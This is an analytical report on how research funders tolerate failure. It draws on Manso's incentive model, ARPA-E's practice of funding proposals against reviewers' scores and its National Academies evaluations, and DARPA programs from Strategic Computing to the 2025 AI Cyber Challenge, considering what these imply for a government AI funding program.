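In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (2014), Xuan Tian and Tracy Wang looked for a similar effect among investors. They measured a venture capital firm's tolerance by how long it had kept funding companies that eventually failed. Among companies that had received venture capital and later went public, those with more tolerant investors produced more patents, and their patents received more citations. The relationship was stronger where the risk of failure was higher, which fits Manso's model.

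Their measure does not distinguish patient investors from those who are slow to admit a mistake, since both may fund a failing company for years. Tian and Wang argue from several further tests that the result does not come merely from tolerant investors choosing more inventive companies. But the sample contains only companies that did well enough to go public, so it leaves out whatever tolerant investors lost on the rest. More patents in these companies therefore do not show that tolerance was profitable overall.

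The laboratory study provides the strongest evidence of the three about cause and effect, because it assigned people to schemes at random. The other two studies examine work much closer to publicly funded research, but they cannot separate the effect of tolerance from the effects of everything that came with it. All three found effects in the same direction, so tolerance probably does change what people attempt. They are much weaker evidence of how large the change would be in a government AI program.

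### What carries over to AI contractors

In the laboratory, Ederer and Manso paid the people who made the choices, whereas a public funder pays a company, which decides how to treat its staff. Even a contractor with a very forgiving contract can pass over an engineer for promotion because an experiment failed. Manso cites the economist Amit Seru, who found that managers in conglomerates were more reluctant to invest in novel projects because headquarters might move their money elsewhere after a failure. A funder that wants researchers to try unusual ideas would have to ask how the contractor will judge those who do.

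The timing of tests also affects which methods researchers try. Suppose the vehicle-finding teams receive their next payment only if they have reached 80 percent accuracy after six months. A team that adapts a standard detector may reach that easily, while a team with a better idea may still be at 60 percent. In Manso's model, the funder should attach little or no reward to the early score and a large reward to accuracy at the end. It should still give the teams their scores promptly, so that they can drop methods that aren't working.

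Funders of AI have an advantage over the funder in the model, who cannot see which method the researcher used. They can inspect code, training records and the results of failed experiments, so they can pay a team partly for carrying out the work it proposed. Manso expects a funder with such information to rely on it more as it becomes more precise, but still to reward results unless it can observe the work perfectly, which is rarely possible. For example, a company with commercial customers might assign its less experienced engineers to the government's project, and the records would not necessarily show this.

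How much tolerance a team needs also depends on how quickly it can experiment. If testing an idea takes an afternoon, the team can fail fifty times before its first review and show the funder only the attempt that worked. The funder's tolerance matters more when a single attempt uses up most of the award, as training a large model might.

The same terms that encourage able people to take risks may also attract people who expect to fail. In Manso's illustration with the $2,000 payment, a researcher who tries the new method collects it 70 percent of the time, while someone with no chance of success collects it every time. Manso says future research should examine how to attract creative workers without also attracting conventional ones and shirkers.

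Evidence from routine work suggests the concern is real. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) studied a company that installed car windshields and switched from hourly wages to payment per installation. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of that gain came from existing workers producing more, and some of the rest came from hiring more productive people. A funder that weakens the link between results and pay may attract fewer such people, and then has to be more selective when choosing teams. HHMI could be generous to the researchers it appointed partly because it had chosen them so selectively.

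### Officials and the visible failure

None of these studies examined the officials who decide what to fund. Those officials' incentives matter at least as much, because a cautious official may never give a contractor the chance to try anything risky. An official who expects to lose a post or a promotion after one conspicuous failure has the same reason to prefer the known method as the researcher in Manso's model who faces dismissal. The official also gains less from success. If the vehicle finder works, the public benefits and the contractor may win more business, but the official's salary stays the same.

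Private managers are similarly cautious, even though they have much more to gain. Manso cites a 2005 survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, in which most financial executives said they would turn down a worthwhile project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. Tian and Wang found that concern about their careers made venture capitalists less tolerant of failure, and that this affected younger, less experienced firms more. Likewise, an official with a long and successful record might survive a failure that would end a newcomer's career.

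Telling staff that failure is welcome may not be enough to make them take more risks. Bank of America once set aside 25 branches to test new products and services, and paid for the experiments from a central fund so that failures would not hurt the branches' budgets. It gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30 percent, but only 10 percent of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader said they were still trying to win acceptance within the bank and that too many failures would prevent it. Senior executives then considered raising the target to 40 percent. It is not clear that this would have removed the team's fear, and it might have encouraged them to run some poorly conceived experiments.

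Program managers under the ARPA model have less to fear from failure, since they serve short terms and do not expect promotion inside the agency. But short terms also weaken the other half of Manso's contract, the reward for long-term success, because managers may leave before their programs' results are clear. A manager who faces neither punishment for failure nor reward for success is somewhat like the participants paid a fixed wage in the lemonade experiment, who explored more than those on ordinary profit sharing but worked less carefully. The hope of a better job afterwards may provide some of the missing incentive. The agencies also try to hire people who care a great deal about the problem, and some participants on the fixed wage worked hard without a financial reason to.

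Agency leaders also face the problem of commitment. DARPA's decision to honor the manager of its failed HTV-2 glider was a fairly credible signal of tolerance because it was public and came after the failure. But a director can speak only for the current leadership. A successor may judge the same failure differently, and members of Congress can hold a hearing on it regardless of what the director promised.

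## How ARPA-E picks disputed projects and how they turn out

Officials who are free to take risks may still choose not to. ARPA-E is a good place to check this because outside experts score every full proposal, but program directors can fund proposals that the experts rated poorly. ARPA-E gave two researchers, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, access to the scores, which let them see how often the directors overruled the experts and what became of the projects the directors chose. The National Academies have also evaluated the agency twice, most recently in August 2026.

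### From concept paper to award

Each program starts from demanding targets like the one for grid storage. Another program from 2010 set a target of no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour for electric-car batteries, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) report in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* that the agency consistently tells applicants their work "may be high risk, but must be feasible". The Department of Energy (2025) says the projects are too early-stage for private investors to support.

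Applicants to ARPA-E first send a concept paper, a brief summary of the idea. Experts from universities, companies and government review it, and the agency encourages some applicants to write a full proposal with milestones, a timeline and a budget. The National Academies examined 10,227 concept papers from the agency's first years. ARPA-E encouraged 19 percent of the applicants to continue and selected about 5 percent for an award. It selected about 11 percent in calls on a specific problem, compared with about 2 percent in open calls for ideas from any area of energy.

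A second set of reviewers, usually about three per proposal, then scores the full proposals. They give one to five points each for the project's potential impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. In the most common weighting, the management plan counts for 10 percent of the overall score and the other three criteria for 30 percent each. The reviewers also write comments, and the applicant can send a short reply, for example to correct a misunderstanding. The program director may therefore know something the reviewers did not know when they scored the proposal.

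After reading each proposal, the reviews and the reply, the program director recommends which projects to fund. The agency's director makes the formal decision but nearly always follows the recommendation. If a program director has a conflict of interest, another one handles the proposal. ARPA-E then negotiates milestones and a budget with each selected team. The awards in the National Academies' data averaged $2.3 million.

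If a funder used this process for the vehicle finder, a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 could beat one with three 4s. The program director might think the reviewer who gave the 1 misunderstood the method, or might already have four proposals much like the one with three 4s.

### Choosing against the reviewers

Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 full proposals submitted to 33 ARPA-E programs between 2009 and 2015. They left out the open calls, where several program directors share the decision. ARPA-E selected 31 percent of the proposals they studied.

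Goldstein and Kearney worked out what each program would have funded if it had followed the reviewers' average scores, to identify the choices that went against the reviewers. The car battery program, for example, selected nine of 74 proposals, so a strict ranking would have funded the nine with the highest averages. They call a project "promoted" if ARPA-E funded it even though it would have missed the cut under this ranking. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent were promoted. The share is 47 percent if proposals are ranked by their highest score and 52 percent if they are ranked by their lowest. The National Academies' 2017 assessment gives 49 percent, but Goldstein and Kearney also did that analysis, as the committee's consultants, so it is not independent confirmation.

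About 69 percent of projects would have been promoted if ARPA-E had ignored the scores, as a lottery would, and none if it had followed them strictly. The actual figure is closer to 69 percent than to zero, but the scores still mattered. Each additional point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking.

Overruling the reviewers is a fairly small step, because an average of three scores is not very precise. The reviewers disagreed so much that a different three could easily have moved a typical proposal's average by 0.4 points or more. The gap between selected and rejected proposals in the National Academies' data was also 0.4 points (3.7 versus 3.3). Many promoted projects might therefore have ranked high enough with different reviewers.

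Among proposals with the same average score, program directors also seemed to favor those that divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 4, 3 and 2 had about a 14 percentage point better chance of funding than one with three 3s. When they excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, this result was no longer statistically significant, but a related one became stronger. A high score from at least one reviewer improved a proposal's chances even after they accounted for its median and lowest scores, while a low score from one reviewer made little difference. So program directors were probably looking for proposals that at least one reviewer thought were excellent, rather than for disagreement itself.

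That is a sensible way to choose when returns are skewed. Averaging the scores favors proposals that nobody objects to, since a proposal can only average close to 5 if every reviewer likes it. A funder hoping for a few very large successes should care more about whether an informed person sees a chance of one than about the average. A single enthusiast can easily be wrong, so the program director has to judge whether the enthusiasm is justified.

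Goldstein and Kearney also checked whether any of 15 words in reviewers' comments, such as "risky", "novel" and "impossible", predicted selection. Only "creative" did, after they accounted for the average score. If one of three reviewers called a proposal creative, its chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher. However, the word appeared in only 2 percent of reviews, and with 15 words tested, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would show such a strong relationship by luck.

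Program directors promoted some proposals for reasons that had little to do with a taste for risk. Goldstein and Kearney interviewed nine current and former members of ARPA-E's technical staff and learned that program directors try to include several approaches in each program. The battery program funded new materials, new manufacturing processes and designs that used no lithium. A director who wants one project of each kind will sometimes choose the best lithium-free proposal over the fifth-best lithium one, even if the lithium-free proposal has lower scores. Outside reviewers can't make that comparison because they each see only a few proposals.

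Some directors wanted a mix of safe and risky projects, while others preferred only risky ones. The share of promoted projects ranged from about 30 percent in one program to 91 percent in another. An agency with a tolerant policy can therefore still run some fairly cautious programs.

### Whether the promoted projects did as well

Goldstein and Kearney compared the 165 finished projects, which had received $393 million, on three early signs of progress: publications, patent applications and what they call market engagement. Market engagement includes private follow-on funding, a further government partnership, a new company, a sale of the company or its shares, and a commercial product. The table gives the difference between promoted projects and the rest, adjusted for program, organization type and award size. The last column gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval, calculated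 from Goldstein and Kearney's standard errors.

| Result by the end of the study | All projects | Promoted projects compared with others | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 points lower | 20 lower to 9 higher |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher | 20 lower to 25 higher |
| Market engagement | 32% | 3.1 points higher | 14 lower to 20 higher |
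| At least one of the three | 75% | 4.2 points higher | 10 lower to 18 higher |
| All three | 8% | 1.6 points lower | 16 lower to 13 higher |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so Goldstein and Kearney conclude that the promoted projects did equally well on average. But the ranges are too wide to show that the two groups were equal. Promoted projects could have been anywhere from 14 percentage points less likely to 20 points more likely to reach the market. A 14-point disadvantage would be large, since only 32 percent of all projects reached the market.

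Redefining promotion by a project's highest or lowest score gave ten more comparisons. Projects whose lowest score was low were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, and somewhat less likely to show any of the three signs of progress. With 15 comparisons in all, one or two such results could easily arise by chance, but they are still a reason not to dismiss a hostile reviewer entirely.

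Low scores may still be informative despite the equal averages. Program directors chose which low-scoring proposals to promote, presumably favoring those they knew something good about, such as a convincing reply to a criticism. If they judged well, these proposals would do about as well as the high-scoring ones, while the low-scoring proposals they rejected might have done badly. A funder that picked low-scoring proposals by lottery should not expect the same results.

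Nor does the study show that program directors chose better than a ranking would have. Every promoted project took the place of a higher-scoring one, and ARPA-E has no results for projects it did not fund. Those projects might have done better or worse. Goldstein and Kearney say so themselves. (Kearney, as the paper discloses, also works for a venture firm that invests in some companies with ARPA-E funding.)

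Research on other funders does not settle whether reviewers should have more influence. The National Academies cite a study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha of grants from the National Institutes of Health, in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer later patents. Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that scores predicted results only among the very best-rated grants. An experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which is a reason to let someone overrule them. But discretion can also make decisions worse. In a study of hiring, employees whom managers had chosen despite low test scores left their jobs sooner than those with higher scores.

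Papers and patent applications are also poor measures of rare large successes. The National Academies pointed out in 2017 that promoted projects might produce more big successes and more complete failures, with the same average. The 165 projects are too few to show such a difference reliably, and none had time to transform an industry, since the oldest began only six years before the study ended.

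### What the National Academies found

The first National Academies assessment, in 2017, compared ARPA-E with two other parts of the Department of Energy. The Office of Science mainly supports basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy supports more applied work. The National Academies reported these results:

| Office | Awards with a publication | Awards with a patent | Funding per patent |
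|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | 44% | 13% | $8.2 million |
| Office of Science | 27% | 2% | $18.1 million |
| Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy | 18% | 5% | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E's lead over the Office of Science in publications disappeared after adjusting for differences such as award size and length. Its lead in patents remained, but the Office of Science funds basic research, which is not meant to produce many patents. Although it was too early to look for transformational technologies, the committee concluded that ARPA-E was "not failing and is not in need of reform". A quarter of the projects had received follow-on funding.

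By the time of the second evaluation, which Congress requested in 2020, ARPA-E had a much longer record, and the committee could make a better comparison, between companies that had won an award and companies that had applied and been rejected. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), the National Academies' announcement of the results, reports that the winners had a greater increase in patents and follow-on funding in the years after the award. Grist reports that the winners were "much more likely" to get both, and that about 40 percent of grants led to "crowding in", where other companies try to copy a technology after a start-up shows it is feasible.

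News reports on the evaluation give different totals for follow-on funding. ARPA-E had provided more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, which led to at least 173 new companies. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that those companies raised $15.2 billion from private equity investors, while Grist puts "additional funding" at more than $20 billion. AAU (2026), an association of research universities, had published the $15.2 billion figure in March, but as private follow-on investment in ARPA-E projects generally. Another AAU summary says that 258 projects raised nearly $15 billion, so the $15.2 billion probably includes money raised by older companies as well as the 173 new ones.

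Grist's larger figure is apparently a broader measure and may include public money. AAU also cites over $22 billion, but that is the market value of 34 companies, not the money they raised. The best-supported total for private follow-on funding is $15.2 billion.

It came from 258 of the portfolio's 1,700 projects, or about 15 percent, which fits the skewed pattern that advocates of failure tolerance expect. Some of the other projects are recent, though, and many university projects were never meant to attract investors.

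AAU points out that private investors have put in more than three times what ARPA-E spent. That ratio counts their money whether or not the technology ever works, and some of them would have invested without ARPA-E, so it is not a rate of return.

The committee also found that ARPA-E's program directors are now more often late in their careers or from national laboratories, and that fewer have worked only in industry. Most have never had a role at a start-up. In 2017, by comparison, 34 percent of the 32 program directors studied had worked only in industry, and late-career directors managed 43 percent of the projects. The committee recommended actively recruiting people with more varied experience and at different career stages.

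This change may not make the agency more cautious. Someone near retirement may worry less about a conspicuous failure than someone who needs another job in three years. The greater danger may be that people with similar careers have similar ideas about which approaches are promising. Goldstein and Kearney's data could help to test this if ARPA-E extended them. The data cover proposals only through 2015, so they cannot show whether today's program directors overrule reviewers as often as their predecessors did.

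The committee also wants ARPA-E to create performance measures that reward risk taking while keeping investments focused on gaps in energy technology. The agency could easily raise the proportion of promoted projects by funding bad proposals, just as it could meet a target failure rate that way. A better measure would also include the director's reasons for choosing each project and whether the project tested the idea that made it attractive. The committee separately asked the agency to share more of what it learns from projects that miss their milestones.

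Its other main recommendation was to triple funding from roughly $40 million to $120 million a year for SCALEUP, which helps earlier award winners prepare their technologies for the market. The administration had asked Congress to cut ARPA-E's budget by almost half.

ARPA-E paid for the evaluation. The National Academies also disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One was a partner in a firm that invests in energy companies, some of them funded by ARPA-E, and the other oversaw laboratory staff with current ARPA-E awards. The National Academies judged that they could not find the same expertise elsewhere. These connections are a reason to look closely at how strong the central comparison is, though they don't make the findings wrong.

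### Why winners might have done better anyway

Comparing winners with rejected applicants is better than comparing them with companies in general, because both groups sought funding for an idea. But this comparison has the same selection problem as the HHMI study. If ARPA-E is at all good at choosing applicants who are likely to succeed, its winners would do better even if the awards had no effect.

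Suppose 100 start-ups apply for an award. Half are strong and have a 40 percent chance of attracting investors without it, and half are weak and have a 10 percent chance. A fairly skilled program director funds 30 start-ups, 24 of which are strong. Even if the award makes no difference, 34 percent of the winners will attract investors, compared with 21 percent of the rejected start-ups. The better the director is at picking strong start-ups, the more this comparison exaggerates the effect of the award.

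When an agency funds strictly by score, evaluators can sometimes measure the effect of an award by comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be almost the same, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. ARPA-E's effect is hard to measure because its program directors can choose any proposal, which means there is no cutoff. An evaluator could compare winners and losers with identical scores, but the director had some reason for preferring the winner, and that reason may also explain why the winner did better.

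Over several years, a partial lottery would give evaluators a fair comparison. A program director could choose most projects in the usual way and then draw lots among a few that seemed equally good. Because the director has no clear preference among them, the lottery should do the program little harm.

Researchers could also use the later records of rejected applicants to answer the question that Goldstein and Kearney had to leave open. If rejected companies with high scores did much better than rejected companies with low scores, the reviewers probably saw something that the program directors missed. Neither group received an award, so the award could not explain the difference.

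An award may also influence investors by acting as a seal of approval. This can be useful because ARPA-E's experts may learn things about a battery that an investor could not easily check, and the 2026 evaluation describes the agency's investments as providing "valuable technical validation". But some of the money may simply move from one company to another. If an investor plans to put $10 million into one of two equally good battery companies and picks the one with the award, the comparison shows a $10 million advantage for the winner, although the industry received nothing extra. Crowding in has the opposite effect on the comparison. If a rejected company raises money because an ARPA-E project showed that the company's technology could work, the award looks less valuable than it was.

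The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion. Goldstein and Kearney cite a 2020 study in *Nature Energy* by Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger and colleagues, which found that start-ups with ARPA-E support were more innovative than other clean-technology start-ups but that an investment gap might remain. The 2026 evaluation's result on funding was more favorable. Both could be right, because applicants ARPA-E rejected may be weaker than the average start-up, so winners can easily look good beside them. Across the two studies, the evidence that ARPA-E's companies invent more is better than the evidence that they become stronger businesses.

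Even if an award brings in private money, the technology may never reach customers. Grist describes two companies that ARPA-E supported. Fervo, which makes electricity from underground heat, had support as early as 2019. It has since built successful demonstration projects, sold shares to the public and begun signing agreements with Google to power data centers. Natron, which developed sodium-ion batteries, announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024 but could not find investors to build it, and closed in 2025. Any private money Natron raised after its award would still count as follow-on funding, as Fervo's does. Grist attributes Natron's failure largely to falling investor interest in electric vehicles after the 2024 election, so the closure is poor evidence that ARPA-E chose a bad technology.

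Some of these problems are visible much earlier. The 2017 committee praised the choice of projects in a program on new materials for power electronics, but noticed that most of the industry's major companies were not taking part. If the research succeeded, there might be nobody ready to manufacture the results. John P. Nelson (2021), who studied how people justify and report on ARPA-E's work, argues that the measures funders publish often do not imply much public benefit.

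Finally, the comparison measures the effect of receiving an award, which combines money, advice and an endorsement. Gary Marchant, the law professor who chaired the 2026 committee, said that ARPA-E's unusual organization was central to its success. He may be right, but the comparison can't show this, because a more conventional agency's winners might also outperform its rejected applicants. Testing his claim would require comparing ARPA-E with a similar agency that spent the same money on the highest-scoring proposals.

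### What would differ for AI

ARPA-E's awards last about three years, but energy technologies often need decades and a great deal of capital to reach the market. AI software can reach users much faster, so an AI funder might learn within a program manager's term whether the promoted projects were doing as well as the others, and adjust its choices. Early success in AI may also not last as long. A team could beat every rival at finding vehicles in its first year and then lose its advantage when a better general-purpose model came out.

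Disagreements between reviewers are often cheaper to settle in AI than in energy. If two experts disagree about whether a vehicle finder trained on computer-generated pictures would work on real photographs, the program manager could pay the team for a month's trial on a few thousand photographs before deciding on the full award. Settling the same kind of dispute in energy may require building expensive equipment. Large AI training runs are more like energy projects, because a small trial may not show how a method will perform at full scale.

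Slow reviews are a bigger problem in AI, since a proposal can be out of date by the time reviewers have scored it and the applicant has replied. Patel (2026), in *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*, reports that ARPA-E is testing a new approach to exploratory research outside its established programs, partly to speed up funding decisions. An AI funder could save time by asking for shorter proposals. It should still collect reviewers' scores before the manager chooses, so that others can later check which choices went against the scores.

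ARPA-E's usual measures of success would also work less well for AI. AI teams often publish their methods and code or keep them secret, so a count of patents would miss much of what they invent. Follow-on funding is hard to interpret when private investors are already eager to back AI companies. A company might raise $100 million for a commercial product that has nothing to do with its government project. The classified vehicle finder has only one customer, so it could work very well without attracting any private money. The funder would learn more from the software's accuracy on photographs the team had never seen, and from whether analysts were still using it a year later.

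## How DARPA tests rival teams in AI

When experts disagree about the best approach to an AI problem, DARPA often pays several teams to try different ones and gives them all the same test. It has run AI programs like this for decades, but it has kept poor records of what happened to the results.

### From an idea to a final exam

A program usually starts with a manager's idea. The manager may first pay for a "seedling", a quick project to find out whether the idea is plausible. Ranka (2019), in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, describes a seedling's purpose as moving an idea "from disbelief to doubt". Ranka, who managed DARPA programs from 2008 to 2013, thinks a manager should have at least one workable approach in mind to estimate cost and time, but should not limit the program to that approach.

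The manager must then answer the eight questions of the Heilmeier Catechism. For the vehicle finder, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Find military vehicles in satellite photographs automatically |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Analysts search by eye and have time for a tenth of the photographs |
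| What is new, and why might it work? | Training on computer-generated pictures, which helped in a seedling |
| Who cares? | Analysts, who could check likely sightings instead of empty desert |
| What are the risks? | Camouflage, bad weather and unfamiliar vehicles |
| How much will it cost? | $30 million |
| How long will it take? | Three years |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Finding 80 percent of vehicles after 18 months and 95 percent at the end, with few false alarms |

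Ranka believes that bad answers can expose a program nobody has thought through, but not that good answers can predict success. Zoldi writes in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* that DARPA's current director, Stephen Winchell, uses a shorter list of four questions. One is which measurements would prove or disprove the idea.

After the director approves a program, the manager takes about a month to publish a call for proposals. Teams have 45 to 60 days to reply, and choosing among them takes about two more months. The call specifies what a solution must achieve but leaves the method open, so the manager can compare very different approaches on one scale.

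Tests are fairest when someone other than the competitors runs them. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, describes an example in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. His program aimed to build AI that could coach small human teams. Some groups built the AI, while a separate group built a virtual game to test it in, designed the experiments and ran the evaluations. All the groups met every six months, sometimes with 200 people present.

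DARPA programs have a fixed end date, typically three to six years after the start, but their milestones are more flexible. Windham reports that some directors have declined to judge projects by milestones that proved unrealistic, while others made managers get formal approval to change one. Requiring approval is safer, because a manager who can quietly lower a milestone can make a failure look like a success.

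DARPA's idea of failure is also generous. In Ranka's account, a program fails only if the manager did the job badly, not if the problem was too hard. Outsiders also need to know the program's goals and whether it met them.

### A billion dollars for thinking machines

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). It aimed to improve chips, computers and AI software together, and to use them in three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Each system depended on advances in several of these technologies, so one weak part could hold up everything else.

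In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometer of road at roughly 3 kilometers per hour. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometers per hour, but it never became the scout DARPA wanted, one that could find its own way across open country. Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative produced significant technical advances but never achieved machine intelligence, and that a common goal did not solve the problem of coordinating so many projects.

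The initiative's work on speech recognition had a more lasting influence. DARPA gave rival teams the same recordings to transcribe, and a government standards laboratory scored the results. Researchers could then see which methods worked best, and shared tests like these became normal in AI.

Some of the progress would have come without DARPA. Commercial demand was already making computers faster. Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues in Germany had a van driving itself at 96 kilometers per hour on an empty motorway in 1987. A motorway is much easier to drive on than rough country, but their van shows that research on self-driving vehicles did not depend on DARPA's money. DARPA's clearest contribution to self-driving vehicles was probably supporting researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who kept working on them after the initiative ended.

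### Did one logistics tool repay everything?

Defenders of DARPA's early AI spending often cite the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped the US military schedule transport during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, reports that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time and took hours to produce plans that would otherwise have taken weeks. According to the textbook, DARPA stated that this one application had more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI.

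The claim that DART repaid DARPA's spending on AI comes from DARPA, which benefits from it, and the textbook gives no calculation. Other versions put the payback in 1995, several years after the war. To check the claim, someone would need to know what DARPA had spent on AI, how much DART saved, and how much of that planners could have saved with ordinary scheduling software.

The claim could be true, because moving half a million troops and their equipment is so expensive that cutting the cost by even a small percentage would save a great deal of money. If it is true, DART is an excellent example of one success paying for many failures. But until someone publishes the figures, the claim is weak evidence that this happened.

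### The desert races

For its Grand Challenge in March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a 142-mile course across the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 finalists finished, and the best vehicle traveled less than eight miles. DARPA kept the money and announced another race with a $2 million prize. In October 2005, all but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. Five completed the 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours.

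A prize puts most of the financial risk on the competitors. In 2004, DARPA paid to organize the race but not for the vehicles that failed. The size of the prize therefore understates the total cost of the race. If 20 teams each spend $500,000 to compete for $2 million, they spend $10 million in total. Universities and companies may accept that risk for the publicity or the experience, but a good team without a sponsor may not be able to enter.

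The first race was a useful failure largely because DARPA held a second one 19 months later. The teams had learned how their vehicles behaved on a real desert course and had time to fix them. Stanford, which had not competed in 2004, used machine learning to combine precise laser measurements of the ground nearby with camera images of the road farther ahead. This let its vehicle, Stanley, detect drivable road from far enough away to travel faster.

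The races probably sped up the arrival of driverless cars, though computers and sensors were improving anyway and the cars would almost certainly have come eventually. One of the 2005 competitors later developed a spinning laser sensor that most finishers used in DARPA's 2007 race through a mock city. Google hired several leading competitors for the project it started in 2009, which became the driverless taxi company Waymo. Military use has lagged far behind. Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and the Pentagon fell far short of that.

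### The assistant behind Siri

In 2003, DARPA began the Personalized Assistant that Learns program, which funded a team at Carnegie Mellon and a larger one led by SRI International, a research institute in California. SRI's project, CALO, involved about 300 researchers and cost around $150 million over five years, by the usual estimate. The researchers tried to build an office assistant that could organize email, meetings and tasks, and improve by watching its user. In yearly tests, evaluators compared the assistant with a version that had not learned from use, to measure how much of its performance came from learning.

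SRI turned some of this work into a company, Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. The first Siri was much less ambitious than CALO. It used existing web services to handle a few common tasks, such as booking a restaurant, and relied on another company's speech recognition. CALO did not achieve its broader goal of an assistant that learned to run an office, but the attempt helped its researchers see which parts people could already use. The Army also adopted some of the program's technology in a command system, where officers could teach the software a routine task by demonstrating it.

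Talking assistants would probably have appeared at about the same time without DARPA's money. Google offered voice search on phones by 2008, and Amazon and Google soon had their own assistants. DARPA's money probably helped Apple to be first, but that matters less to the public than whether such assistants exist.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build systems that could find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA organized the contest with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. DARPA (2024) set the total prize money at $29.5 million, with only $8.5 million for the top three teams in the final. Most of the rest went to teams at earlier stages, including small businesses that might not have been able to compete at their own expense.

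Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results in *SoK*. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real programs and gave each team $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for AI models. The teams' systems then ran on their own for 143 hours. A team could earn up to two points for proving that a flaw existed and up to six for repairing it. Teams could also earn points for assessing other tools' warnings and for matching each repair to the right flaw.

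| Team | Points for proving flaws | Points for repairs | Points lost to inaccuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

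Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent and repaired 25 percent, but that was a different test with tighter limits on computing. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70. Correcting it to 63 raised the share found from 77 to 86 percent.

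The ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best ideas. The systems of Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the final, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that. 42-b3yond-6ug came second at proving flaws, but a bug in the software that submitted its repairs ruined its score. A program manager who kept only the top three teams would have dropped 42-b3yond-6ug for a mistake that was probably easy to fix. DARPA tried to catch such problems beforehand with three practice rounds that didn't count. This is close to the best approach under Manso's model, since teams could fail early without penalty and still find out what had gone wrong.

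Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the flaws were to find and repair. A standard tool that feeds a program varied inputs until it crashes found 34 of the 63. A general-purpose coding agent, using an AI model from early 2025, repaired 33. These tools had an easier job than the competitors, because the researchers pointed them to the right parts of the code and gave the coding agent proof of each flaw. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Several of the researchers are from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning Team Atlanta, but this conclusion does not favor the winners. The competitors did find 22 flaws that the standard tool missed.

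The scoring penalized mistakes lightly because the organizers wanted to encourage experiments. The fraction of points a team lost was the fourth power of the share of its submissions that were wrong, so a team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6 percent of its points, and one that was wrong 60 percent of the time lost 13 percent. But the people who maintain open-source software, often as volunteers, have to check every report they receive. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reporting flaws after AI-written submissions overwhelmed them. A system tuned to this contest might submit far more reports than maintainers want.

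DARPA put the average cost of a successfully completed task at $152. That covers only computing and AI models in the final, on which the teams spent $359,000 in all, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The prize money was about 80 times that total. The $152 figure is useful for estimating what such a system might cost to run, but not for judging whether the challenge was worth the money.

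### What happened to the winning systems

The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and engineers later reproduced 27, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. Some did not count as security problems under the affected projects' own rules, and the maintainers had already fixed others.

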